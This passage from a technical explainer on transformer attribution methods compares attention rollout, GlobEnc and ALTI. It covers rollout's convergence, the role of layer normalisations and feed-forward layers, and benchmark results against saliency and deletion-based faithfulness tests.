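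Later papers make different but compatible claims about how residual connections affect the collapse. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that attention with a residual connection raises the rank of almost every input that doesn't already have full rank, even without the feed-forward layer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes residual connections as one of several things that can slow the collapse. Both can be true because rank counts every independent direction, however tiny, so vectors that differ only in the ninth decimal place can still have full rank.

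*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in trained transformers the vectors at many positions, though not all, end up pointing in the same direction. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), the strength of the residual connections and the size of the initial weights together determine whether an untrained model collapses. Assigning the residual connection a fixed 50% therefore ignores its actual strength, which affects how distinct the positions stay.

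### Rollout's own convergence

Rollout multiplies tables of averages, so its rows converge as well. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this in July 2026 with a standard tool from probability theory, the Dobrushin coefficient. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout table:

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j\lvert R_{ij}-R_{kj}\rvert .$$

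The coefficient is 0 if every position has the same scores for the input words, and 1 if two positions draw on entirely different words. Applied to rollout, the theory gives the bound

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(W^{(l)})}{2} .$$

If all positions in a layer attend in the same way, $\kappa(W)$ is 0 and the layer halves the differences. Biccari and colleagues also prove that a single layer can't shrink them by much more than half, because the identity matrix puts half of each row's weight on the position itself. The bound based on $\kappa(W)$ doesn't guarantee convergence, since $\kappa(W)$ could approach 1 with depth.

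Convergence was strong in their experiments. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable, and computed the coefficient for the rollout averaged over the test data. The last column shows the coefficient if all positions attended identically in every layer, which is exactly $0.5^L$.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | Coefficient with identical attention |
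|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The measured values are close to those for identical attention. At 11 layers, rollout gives virtually the same scores for every position, and the small remaining difference is about what the assumed 50% residual share alone would leave. With BERT's measured residual share of 81.2%, identical attention would still leave a coefficient of 0.08 after 12 layers, and the positions would remain distinguishable.

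The rollout rows can converge without the model's hidden vectors converging. The models explained about 69% of the variance in age at every depth, while their rollout rows became almost identical. In a deep model, the scores for [CLS] may therefore have little to do with [CLS] in particular and may mostly reflect which tokens receive attention from the text as a whole. The rows could converge more slowly in language models, because some heads, such as those that attend to the next word, attend to a different place from each position.

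The rows converge to scores that still differ between words, and differ more in trained models than in untrained ones. But these scores didn't match gradient-based attribution well. Rollout and a gradient method agreed on half to three-quarters of the top six variables, depending on depth, while the correlation between their full rankings was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, and don't present it as a faithful attribution.

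### Rollout in vision models

Rollout is still used in 2026, especially for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it to compare a model's attention with human attention, because last-layer maps and averages over layers ignore how attention accumulates on the way to [CLS]. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, calls rollout empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

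Rollout has had mixed results in tests. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, erased pixels from maps of defects on silicon wafers, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the model's confidence. A low score means that the explanation identified the pixels that mattered. A vision transformer with rollout scored 0.211, and three other models with a gradient-based method scored between 0.432 and 0.525. But a method that only masks parts of the image and measures the effect on the output scored about 0.1 for all four models, and the order of the models reversed when the researchers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

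In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), rollout had the lowest faithfulness of four methods on ordinary photographs, at 0.27 compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for the others. In one set of images containing objects of two classes, it fell to 0.15, while the others reached 0.40 to 0.46. The gap is probably wider there because rollout produces the same map for every class.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, using a version of rollout that still gives the residual connection a share of one half. Rollout's maps were consistently stable when the input changed slightly, but poor at locating the object. Strong convergence would produce maps like these, because multiplying many tables of averages smooths out differences between images as well as between positions.

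## 2022: GlobEnc, which adds the second layer normalisation

The split by Kobayashi and colleagues stops at the output of the attention block, halfway through a layer. The vectors then pass through the feed-forward layer, a second residual connection and a second layer normalisation before reaching the next layer. Rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers, so each table should run from the vectors entering one layer to those entering the next. In 2022, Modarressi and colleagues built such tables by continuing the split through the second normalisation, and called the method GlobEnc. When they compared scores with gradient saliency, including both normalisations gave better agreement than including neither, while including only the first left little agreement.

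### The algorithm

GlobEnc takes the attention weights and hidden vectors from a single forward pass and then works in five steps.

1. In each layer, split the attention block's output at every position $i$ into one part per input position, with the first residual connection and normalisation included. Let $u_{i,j}$ be the part from position $j$.
2. Carry each part through the second residual connection, which leaves it unchanged, and through the second normalisation. Let $\tilde x_i$ be the attention block's output, $p_i=\tilde x_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde x_i)$ the vector that enters the second normalisation, and $\gamma_2$ the learned weights there. The part becomes

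$$v_{i,j}=\frac{u_{i,j}-m(u_{i,j})}{s(p_i)}\odot\gamma_2 .$$

3. Take the length of each part, $N_{i,j}=\lVert v_{i,j}\rVert$. These lengths form the layer's contribution matrix, with one row per output position.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers: $R=N^{(L)}\cdots N^{(1)}$.
5. Read the row of $R$ for [CLS], which has one score for each input token.

Unlike the original rollout, GlobEnc adds no identity matrix, because each position's own part already contains the vector from the residual connection.

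Step 4 uses only the lengths of the parts, so it loses their directions. Suppose a position holds the vector (1, 1), where the first number comes from token A and the second from token B, and a head in the next layer reads only the first number. The head passes on only A's contribution, but the product of the matrices credits both tokens equally.

### What remains of the feed-forward layer

Apart from constants, the exact output of the layer at position $i$ is

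$$\sum_j v_{i,j}+\frac{F_i-m(F_i)}{s(p_i)}\odot\gamma_2,\qquad F_i=\mathrm{FFN}(\tilde x_i).$$

GlobEnc keeps the sum and drops the second term, $F_i$, which cannot be split exactly by token. $F_i$ then affects the result only through the divisor $s(p_i)$, which is the same for every part of a position.

In the previous section's example, the position's own part after the first normalisation was (1.5, −0.5, 0, −1) and the context part was (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 0), which add up to (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose the feed-forward layer outputs this same vector. Then $p_i$ is (2, −2, 2, −2), with a standard deviation of 2, and the second normalisation halves both parts (taking $\gamma_2=1$). Their lengths fall from 1.87 and 1.22 to 0.94 and 0.61, so the context's share stays at 40%. The feed-forward layer has supplied half of the output vector, but GlobEnc does not assign that half to any token.

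Suppose instead that the feed-forward layer outputs (0.5, 0.5, −1, 0), which is the context part with its signs reversed. The context then disappears from the real output, yet GlobEnc still gives it 40%, because nothing the feed-forward layer computes can change the shares within a row. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises this objection, noting that feed-forward layers hold most of an encoder's parameters and may change the vectors significantly.

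### Rows that don't add up to 1

Unlike attention weights, the lengths in a row of $N$ do not add up to 1. The GlobEnc formula multiplies them without first dividing each row by its sum. Modarressi and colleagues normalised lengths this way only for a variant that adds a fixed 50% for the residual connection. Modarressi and Fayyaz later published code on Hugging Face for a successor to GlobEnc, and the code's rollout option also multiplies the lengths as they are.

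The choice can change which token ranks first. Suppose that in layer 2, [CLS] receives a contribution of length 2 from token A's position, 3 from token B's position, and 0 from its own. The rows from layer 1 are as follows.

| Position | Length from token A | Length from token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Multiplying the lengths gives token A a score of 2 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 15 and token B a score of 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. If we first divide every row by its sum, token A gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 and token B gets 0.55, so the order reverses.

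Dividing each row by its sum seems better justified. The matrix of layer 2 already measures how much each position's whole vector contributes, so the rows of layer 1 only need to split that amount among the input tokens. Layer normalisation also gives all whole vectors about the same length. A large row sum therefore often means that the parts of the position's vector cancel each other, which is no reason to give the position more weight.

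But dividing would also cancel $s(p_i)$, the factor through which the feed-forward layer makes some positions' rows larger than others. This is the layer's only effect on the scores in GlobEnc as published. Modarressi and colleagues don't compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in BERT.

### The test against saliency

They trained BERT-base on the classification tasks MNLI (sentence pairs), SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and HateXplain (hate speech detection). For each validation text, they ranked the tokens separately by their scores for [CLS] after the last layer and by saliency, the length of gradient times input for the correct class. The table gives the average correlation between the two rankings. All rows use rollout, but with different matrices.

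| What each layer's matrix contains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual share fixed at 50% | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, residual share measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, residual share fixed at 50% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, with the residual connection's vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
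| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is Abnar and Zuidema's original rollout. It also agreed only weakly with gradients in their test on film reviews. Neither result suggests that rollout identifies the words that matter to a fine-tuned model.

The third row isolates the effect of rollout's 50% guess. Modarressi and colleagues deleted each position's attention to itself, rescaled the other weights, and took the position's own share from the GlobEnc matrices. The attention weights on other positions keep their proportions, yet the correlation on SST-2 rises from −0.24 to 0.19. So the fixed share misdescribes BERT and also makes rollout's scores worse. Correcting it still leaves the scores far below those based on lengths.

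Most of GlobEnc's agreement with saliency comes from changes that Kobayashi and colleagues had already introduced. On SST-2, replacing attention weights with vector lengths raises the agreement by 0.55, and including the residual connection's vector raises it by another 0.29. The two normalisations together add only 0.04. The agreement also varies between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for GlobEnc and about twice that for the methods based on attention weights.

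The pattern is the same in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, a model that learns to detect replaced words instead of filling in masked ones.

| Model and matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, attention weights | −0.38 | −0.61 | −0.41 |
| BERT-large, lengths with the residual connection | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| BERT-large, the same with the first normalisation | −0.07 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
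| BERT-large, GlobEnc | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-base, attention weights | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| ELECTRA-base, lengths with the residual connection | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| ELECTRA-base, the same with the first normalisation | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| ELECTRA-base, GlobEnc | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

GlobEnc has the highest correlation for all nine combinations of model and task. Its correlations are 0.03 to 0.14 higher than those from lengths and the residual connection alone.

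In BERT-large, the tokens that receive the most attention tend to have the least saliency, especially on MNLI. This could be because attention heads give a lot of weight to tokens with short vectors, such as [SEP]. Consistent with this, the correlations with saliency become positive when vector lengths are used instead of attention weights.

### Why one normalisation hurts and two help

Adding only the first normalisation lowers the correlation in all nine cases, to between −0.35 and 0.08. This is surprising because it makes the calculation a more complete description of the attention block.

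All parts in a row share the divisor, so the first normalisation can change their proportions only through the subtracted means and the learned weights. Modarressi and colleagues suspected the learned weights. A few of the 768 dimensions have extreme weights, at least three standard deviations from the mean, and earlier work had found that these outliers strongly affect BERT's performance. The researchers found large negative correlations between the outlier weights of the two normalisations, meaning that where the first has an unusually high weight, the second tends to have a low one.

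A small example shows how this could produce both the drop and the recovery. Suppose token A supplies (0, 0, 1) and token B supplies (3, 4, 0), ignoring the subtraction of means.

| Weights applied | Length of A's part | Length of B's part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| First normalisation, (1, 1, 10) | 10 | 5 |
| Both, with (1, 1, 0.1) for the second | 1 | 5 |

The first normalisation's weights make token A look twice as important as token B, and the second's restore the original proportions. If the calculation stops after the first normalisation, rollout passes A's inflated length to the next layer, although that layer never receives it in the actual model. After 12 layers, the ranking could have little relation to what reaches [CLS].

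The trained models do have the opposed weights, and the drop and recovery occur in all three models. But Modarressi and colleagues only "speculate" that the outliers partly cancel, and they don't test this directly. One could test whether the outliers cause the drop by replacing only the outlier weights of the first normalisation with ordinary values in the calculation and checking whether the correlation recovers.

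The weights of the two normalisations can also be negatively correlated without cancelling out. Suppose two dimensions have weights of 4 and 0.5 in the first normalisation and 0.3 and 1 in the second. The first dimension has the larger weight in one normalisation and the smaller weight in the other, but the products are 1.2 and 0.5, so it still counts more than twice as much as the second dimension.

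The correlation probably drops from 0.73 to −0.21 because including the first normalisation changes which of the other tokens seem to contribute, not because it generally overstates how much each position keeps. In the measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues, including it lowered the average share from other positions only from 22.3% to 18.8%, which could hardly explain such a large drop. If this explanation is correct, the average of 18.8% may be roughly right even though the individual contributions behind it are misleading.

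A test that doesn't use saliency provides separate evidence for the drop. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cues. The lengths of the weighted vectors identified the cue words much better than attention weights, which did worse than random scores. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation to the calculation made the model appear unable to use the cues.

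This test added the residual connection and the normalisation together, so it can't separate their effects. The residual connection may account for part of the loss, since a large share for the masked position itself leaves less for the cue. GlobEnc's matrices, used one layer at a time, didn't identify the cues well either. If the two normalisations simply cancelled out, these matrices might have shown a clearer recovery.

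GlobEnc may miss some of the outliers' effect, even though they later cancel. The feed-forward layer sits between the two normalisations, so it receives the vector while the outlier dimensions are still enlarged. A token that contributes much of those dimensions could strongly influence the feed-forward layer's output, and GlobEnc leaves out that influence.

### Checking a single layer

To see whether the drop also occurs within single layers, Modarressi and colleagues compared the matrices with a modified version of Hidden Token Attribution. To take the size of the input into account, they multiplied each derivative by the number in the input vector that it refers to. The contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $l$ is then

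$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_i^{l}}{\partial h_j^{l-1}}\odot h_j^{l-1}\right\rVert ,$$

with the same norm as in the original. The gradient starts from the previous layer's vectors instead of the input embeddings, so this version, called HTA × inputs, describes one layer at a time.

HTA × inputs is much slower than the methods based on weights and lengths. On a gaming graphics card, it took about two hours to process 256 texts from SST-2, or about 28 seconds per text, while all of those methods together took five seconds.

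The matrices that included only the first normalisation correlated considerably less with HTA × inputs than those that included neither or both. So the problem already exists in single layers, before multiplying matrices across layers could amplify it. The result also offers some support for leaving out the feed-forward layer, because the gradient used in HTA × inputs does cover that layer.

However, these are Pearson correlations between whole maps, and in most rows the position's own contribution is probably much larger than any other. Two maps with similarly strong diagonals can correlate well even if they differ in every other contribution. This may be why GlobEnc's matrices correlate well with the gradient in single layers but fail to identify the cue words, since identifying them depends entirely on the smaller contributions.

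### What combining the layers adds

For SST-2, Modarressi and colleagues also compared saliency with the [CLS] row of a single layer's matrix, without rollout.

| Matrix | Layer 1 | Layer 6 alone | Layer 6 with rollout | Layer 12 alone | Layer 12 with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
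| GlobEnc's matrices | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

At layer 12, combining the layers raises the correlation of GlobEnc's scores from 0.41 to 0.77, as one would expect if the vectors that [CLS] draws on there no longer represent single words.

The three kinds of matrix barely differ in a single layer. In the [CLS] row, the residual connection directly raises only the score of [CLS] itself, so it can hardly affect the ranking. It matters more once the matrices are multiplied, because it then determines how much of each word stays at its own position through the layers. Without the residual connection, rollout adds only 0.04 at layer 12.

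The correlation is about −0.5 even in layer 1, where no earlier layer has mixed information between tokens. In Abnar and Zuidema's small verb model, by contrast, first-layer attention agreed well with word importance. Fine-tuned BERT evidently doesn't bring the important words to [CLS] directly in its first layer. They must arrive later, when other positions may already hold part of their content. Restricting attribution to the one layer where token identity is certain therefore doesn't solve the problem.

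With rollout, the correlation rises steeply over the first few layers and then levels off. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and makes only small adjustments afterwards. They add that the prediction may still change in later layers.

The convergence of rollout's rows could also cause this levelling off by itself, because another layer can hardly change the scores once they are similar for all positions. In the maps for layer 12, the other positions concentrate on the same sentiment words as [CLS]. This may be because BERT has spread the sentiment across the whole text, or because the rows have converged. GlobEnc's larger residual share slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

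GlobEnc's scores look plausible in the examples, though that doesn't guarantee they are faithful. For "a deep and meaningful film", the scores for [CLS] concentrate on "meaningful", and for "big fat waste of time", on "waste". In the first few layers, most of the score for [CLS] is on [CLS] itself.

### Whether saliency is the right yardstick

Modarressi and colleagues treat agreement with saliency as a measure of faithfulness, which works only if saliency is itself faithful. They chose gradient times input because earlier comparisons had found it more faithful than plain gradients, but like any gradient-based method, it can miss an important word when the model's response to that word has flattened out.

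We can calculate how much this matters. Let $r$ be a method's rank correlation with saliency on some text, and $q$ the correlation between saliency and the true importance of the tokens. The method's own correlation with the true importance must lie between

$$rq-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad rq+\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)} .$$

If $q$ is 0.8, a method with $r=0.77$ could have a true correlation anywhere from 0.23 to almost 1, and a method with $r=0.73$ could have one from 0.17 to 0.99. These ranges are nearly the same, so GlobEnc's advantage of 0.04 over the version without normalisations doesn't establish that it is more faithful. The collapse to −0.21 is more informative because, with $q=0.9$, the true correlation would be at most 0.24, while GlobEnc's would be at least 0.41.

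Saliency and GlobEnc both use vector lengths, so neither distinguishes a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it. Both can also rank two words highly when their strong effects cancel out. Because the methods share these weaknesses, their agreement is less convincing than agreement between independent methods would be.

Saliency is computed for the score of one class, whereas GlobEnc stops at the final [CLS] vector and gives the same result for every class. A token could contribute much of that vector in directions that the classifier ignores, so we should expect some disagreement between the two methods even if both are right.

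If agreement with saliency were the only goal, one could use saliency itself, which takes one backward pass per prediction. The two hours of computation were for HTA × inputs. GlobEnc has the advantage of scoring the input tokens for every position and layer, which saliency was not designed to do. The test with [CLS] doesn't check those other scores.

A more direct test deletes words and checks whether the prediction changes, and the next section gives GlobEnc's results on tests of this kind. In a related use, *FrugalPrompt* (2025) chooses which tokens of a prompt to keep by their attribution scores. When it kept half of the tokens, accuracy at judging sentiment stayed between 0.92 and 0.94 for all five language models tested. With two established methods for shortening prompts, accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.71 on the Llama-3 models and GPT-3.5. GlobEnc also did better than DecompX,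 a 2023 successor that includes the feed-forward layer, on most tasks other than reasoning.

These results don't depend on saliency, but they are more about the scores' usefulness than their faithfulness. GPT-3.5's weights are not public, so the scores used to shorten its prompts must have come from a different model. The scores identify words that are informative for the task, and GPT-3.5 can use those words too. The results don't show whether the model that produced the scores relied on them.

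## 2022: ALTI, which measures closeness to the layer's output

GlobEnc measures a token's contribution by the length of the part it supplies. Ferrando and colleagues, working on the same problem at the same time, also used the exact split of the attention block, but they measured distance instead of length, so a part counts for more the closer it is to the block's whole output. They called the method ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). The model's confidence fell more when they deleted the words ALTI scored highest than when they deleted those scored highest by GlobEnc or any gradient method they tried. They also found that the second layer normalisation, which GlobEnc needs to offset the first, hardly affects ALTI.

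### Two objections to length

Two parts of equal length can relate to the output in very different ways because length doesn't measure direction. If a position's output is (3, 1), the parts (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same length, but one raises the output's second number and the other lowers it. In 500 texts from SST-2, Ferrando and colleagues found that the block's outputs tend to point in similar directions, with cosines that can come close to 1. The parts that add up to these outputs point in much more varied directions, almost at random in the first layers.

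The other objection is that outliers can dominate Euclidean length. A few numbers in a hidden vector, such as coordinate 557 in BERT, are far larger than the rest, and Euclidean length squares every number before adding. Suppose token A contributes 10 to a single outlier coordinate, and token B contributes 1 to each of ten ordinary ones. The contributions have Euclidean lengths of 10 and 3.2, but both have a Manhattan length (the sum of the absolute values) of 10.

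### From distances to scores

Let $u_{i,j}$ again be the part that position $j$ supplies to position $i$, with the residual connection and the first normalisation included, and let $\tilde x_i$ be the attention block's output. ALTI first takes the Manhattan distance between them:

$$d_{i,j}=\lVert \tilde x_i-u_{i,j}\rVert_1 .$$

It then subtracts this distance from the Manhattan length of the output, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total for the row:

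$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max\left(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-d_{i,j}\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\;\lVert\tilde x_i\rVert_1-d_{i,k}\right)} .$$

These shares form the layer's contribution matrix $C$. As in rollout, the product $C^{(L)}\cdots C^{(1)}$ gives the scores for the input tokens. For a classifier, the relevant scores are in the [CLS] row. Every row of $C$ sums to 1, so ALTI avoids GlobEnc's problem of unequal row sums. But each matrix covers the layer only up to the output of the attention block, so multiplying the matrices assumes that the feed-forward layer leaves the shares unchanged.

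For example, if a position's three parts are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1), they add up to (3, 1), which has a Manhattan length of 4.

| Part | Distance to (3, 1) | 4 minus the distance | ALTI's share | Share by Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 60% | 48% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 40% | 30% |
| (0, −1) | 5 | −1, replaced by 0 | 0% | 22% |

If no part overshoots the output in any coordinate, each difference is the amount a part adds in the direction of the output minus the amount it adds in the opposite direction, summed over the coordinates. The difference is 2 + 1 = 3 for the part (2, 1) and −1 for (0, −1). Before negative differences are replaced by zero, they all add up to 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, the length of the output.

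### Parts that score zero

The part (0, −1) changed the output's second number from 2 to 1, but ALTI gives it a score of zero. A word that mainly weakens what other words contribute can score zero, however large its effect.

A part can also score zero because it is too large. Suppose the parts are (6, 2), (−4, −2) and (1, 1), which again add up to (3, 1). The part (6, 2) is exactly twice the output, so its distance from the output equals the output's own length, and the difference is 0. The opposing part (−4, −2) also scores zero. The part (1, 1) therefore gets 100%, although it is the shortest of the three.

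A small part at right angles to the output may be the most important case for token identity. If the output is (10, 10) and a token supplies (1, −1), the token gains 1 in one coordinate and loses 1 in the other, so its score is zero. Such a part can still carry information, for instance whether a noun is plural. In BERT, a position's own part usually makes up most of the block's output, so ALTI can give a score of zero to small contributions from context that point in an unrelated direction. A low ALTI score means that a part did little to move the output in its final direction, but the vector may still contain a trace of the token.

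The output $\tilde x_i$ also includes constants that belong to no token, such as the learned offset in layer normalisation, so a part scores higher if it points the same way as these constants. If the outputs at all positions share a direction, a part can also score well just by pointing along it, even though that direction doesn't distinguish one position from another.

Replacing negative results with zero has caused trouble in practice. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on GlobEnc, tested ALTI and GlobEnc on vision transformers. On the standard ViT Base model, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores. On a larger model, EVA Large, ALTI was competitive, while GlobEnc's scores shrank towards zero. Mehri and colleagues attribute the problem in general to multiplying small numbers across layers, and ALTI's failure to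 replacing negative results with zero. Rows that add up to 1 can't shrink in this way, so the zeros probably come from rows in which no part has a positive score, where ALTI's formula divides zero by zero.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Ferrando and colleagues judged ALTI by two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models' decisions. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation marks as important. Then

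$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the important tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so lower is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different words. In the review "terrible, and not worth watching", deleting "terrible" may change little, because the rest is still negative. Deleting "not" leaves "terrible, and worth watching", which is mixed, so comprehensiveness would favour "not". Sufficiency would favour "terrible", because it is clearly negative on its own, while "not" alone is hardly a review.

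ALTI scores every token, so one has to choose how many tokens count as important. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn. Their formula divides the sum of the results by six, one more than the number of steps. Ferrando and colleagues list 0% instead of 1% in the ALTI paper, but give 1% in the instructions for their code. If they used the five steps starting at 1% and the published formula, a comprehensiveness of 0.317 corresponds to an average drop of 38 percentage points.

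### The results

The tests covered BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets. Three were for sentiment classification: SST-2, the longer IMDb film reviews, and Yelp reviews of businesses. In the fourth, the model received a Wikipedia sentence with its verb masked and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. There, Ferrando and colleagues read ALTI's scores from the row for the masked verb.

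The main competitor was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a path and multiplies that average by the difference between the path's two ends. Here the path had 100 steps and started from BERT's placeholder for masked words. For BERT, the table gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency.

| Dataset | Rollout | GlobEnc | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
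| SST-2 | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.255 / 0.022 |
| IMDb | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.308 / 0.031 |
| Verb agreement | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.279 / 0.149 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI has the highest comprehensiveness for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. It also has the lowest sufficiency, apart from a tie on Yelp with one version of integrated gradients. Its lead varies a lot. On SST-2, its comprehensiveness is 0.269 for RoBERTa and 0.332 for DistilBERT, about 0.04 ahead of the next method in each case. For DistilBERT on verb agreement, the lead is only 0.01.

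Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beats integrated gradients by 58% on average in comprehensiveness. This figure matches the average over the four BERT datasets, and Yelp accounts for much of it. The average over all twelve combinations is 39%. The Yelp result is less certain than the others because the paper gives ALTI's comprehensiveness there as 0.255 in one table and 0.221 in another, though either value would be the highest.

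"Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer" argues that ALTI's advantage shows mainly in long texts, where gradient methods tend to miss the decisive words. In one Yelp review, ALTI highlighted "food not good" and "stomach aches", while two gradient methods largely missed them. The averages support the argument less clearly. For BERT, ALTI's lead over integrated gradients is larger on Yelp than on the short sentences of SST-2, but on IMDb it is 0.094, the same as on SST-2.

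The comparison leaves out methods that alter the text, although these do well in deletion tests. One of them, LIME, repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. In the experiments by DeYoung and colleagues, it had higher comprehensiveness than gradients and attention on six of seven datasets. Ferrando and colleagues cite Zaman and Belinkov's *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) and acknowledge that deletion tests favour such methods. The results therefore show only that ALTI outperforms gradient methods and other methods that follow contributions through the layers.

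### Which part of ALTI helps

To find out what made the difference, Ferrando and colleagues changed the method one step at a time. They started with Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the length of each part after the first normalisation, and combined the layers by rollout. Then they replaced Euclidean length with Euclidean distance, and finally switched to Manhattan distance. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2.

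| Measure of contribution | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the part | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.157 |
| Euclidean distance to the output | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| Manhattan distance to the output | 0.317 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

For BERT, about nine-tenths of the improvement comes from replacing length with distance. Distance also works better than length for all three models on the other three datasets. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance helps RoBERTa and DistilBERT more than BERT, and it makes BERT's result on verb agreement slightly worse (0.372 against 0.374). The researchers suspect that the switch matters less for BERT because its vectors point in more varied directions.

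The experiment supports the objection about direction more strongly than the one about outliers. But switching from length to distance also sets many weak contributions to zero before rollout can multiply them, and part of the improvement could come from this pruning. Setting the shortest parts to zero in the length-based version would separate the two effects.

### Ten copies of BERT

Ferrando and colleagues also tested how stable the scores are. They took ten BERT models that differed only in their random weights at the start of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on SST-2. Such models mostly make the same predictions, so one might expect the same words to matter in each.

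For every pair of models, they compared the top quarter of the tokens using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. If two models each pick five tokens and share four, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. They also computed the rank correlation over all tokens. By both measures, ALTI's scores agreed more between models than the gradient methods' scores did.

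This is a useful property, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. Scores taken from a fixed list of sentiment words, without using the model at all, would be identical for all ten copies. Two networks can also reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different scores. ALTI leaves out the feed-forward layers and the classifier, so differences between the models there affect its scores only indirectly.

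### Decisive for GlobEnc, negligible for ALTI

Modarressi and colleagues had found the second normalisation decisive once the first was included. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalisation to ALTI, it had a negligible effect in tests that deleted words from SST-2 texts for all ten copies of BERT. They report similar patterns for other models and datasets.

The two results are compatible because the groups measured contributions differently. The outlier weights that probably caused the drop in GlobEnc's test affect ALTI less. Suppose token A supplies 1 to an outlier coordinate and token B supplies 1 to each of 100 ordinary coordinates. The first normalisation multiplies the outlier coordinate by 20, and the second divides it by 20.

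| Normalisations included | Token A's share by Euclidean length | Token A's share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 1% |
| First only | 67% | 17% |
| Both | 9% | 1% |

When the tokens are ranked by length, token A starts far behind token B, moves well ahead after the first normalisation, and falls behind again after the second. With ALTI, token B stays ahead throughout, so leaving out the second normalisation doesn't change the ranking.

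Manhattan distance can't be the full explanation, since the version of ALTI with Euclidean distance did almost as well without the second normalisation. Cancellation may also play a role. If two tokens contribute +20 and −20 to the same outlier coordinate, the sum there is zero. Both contributions are large when measured by length, but they lie far from the output by either distance, so the tokens score zero if they contribute nothing else. Shrinking the two numbers to +1 and −1 greatly reduces the lengths but leaves the scores at zero.

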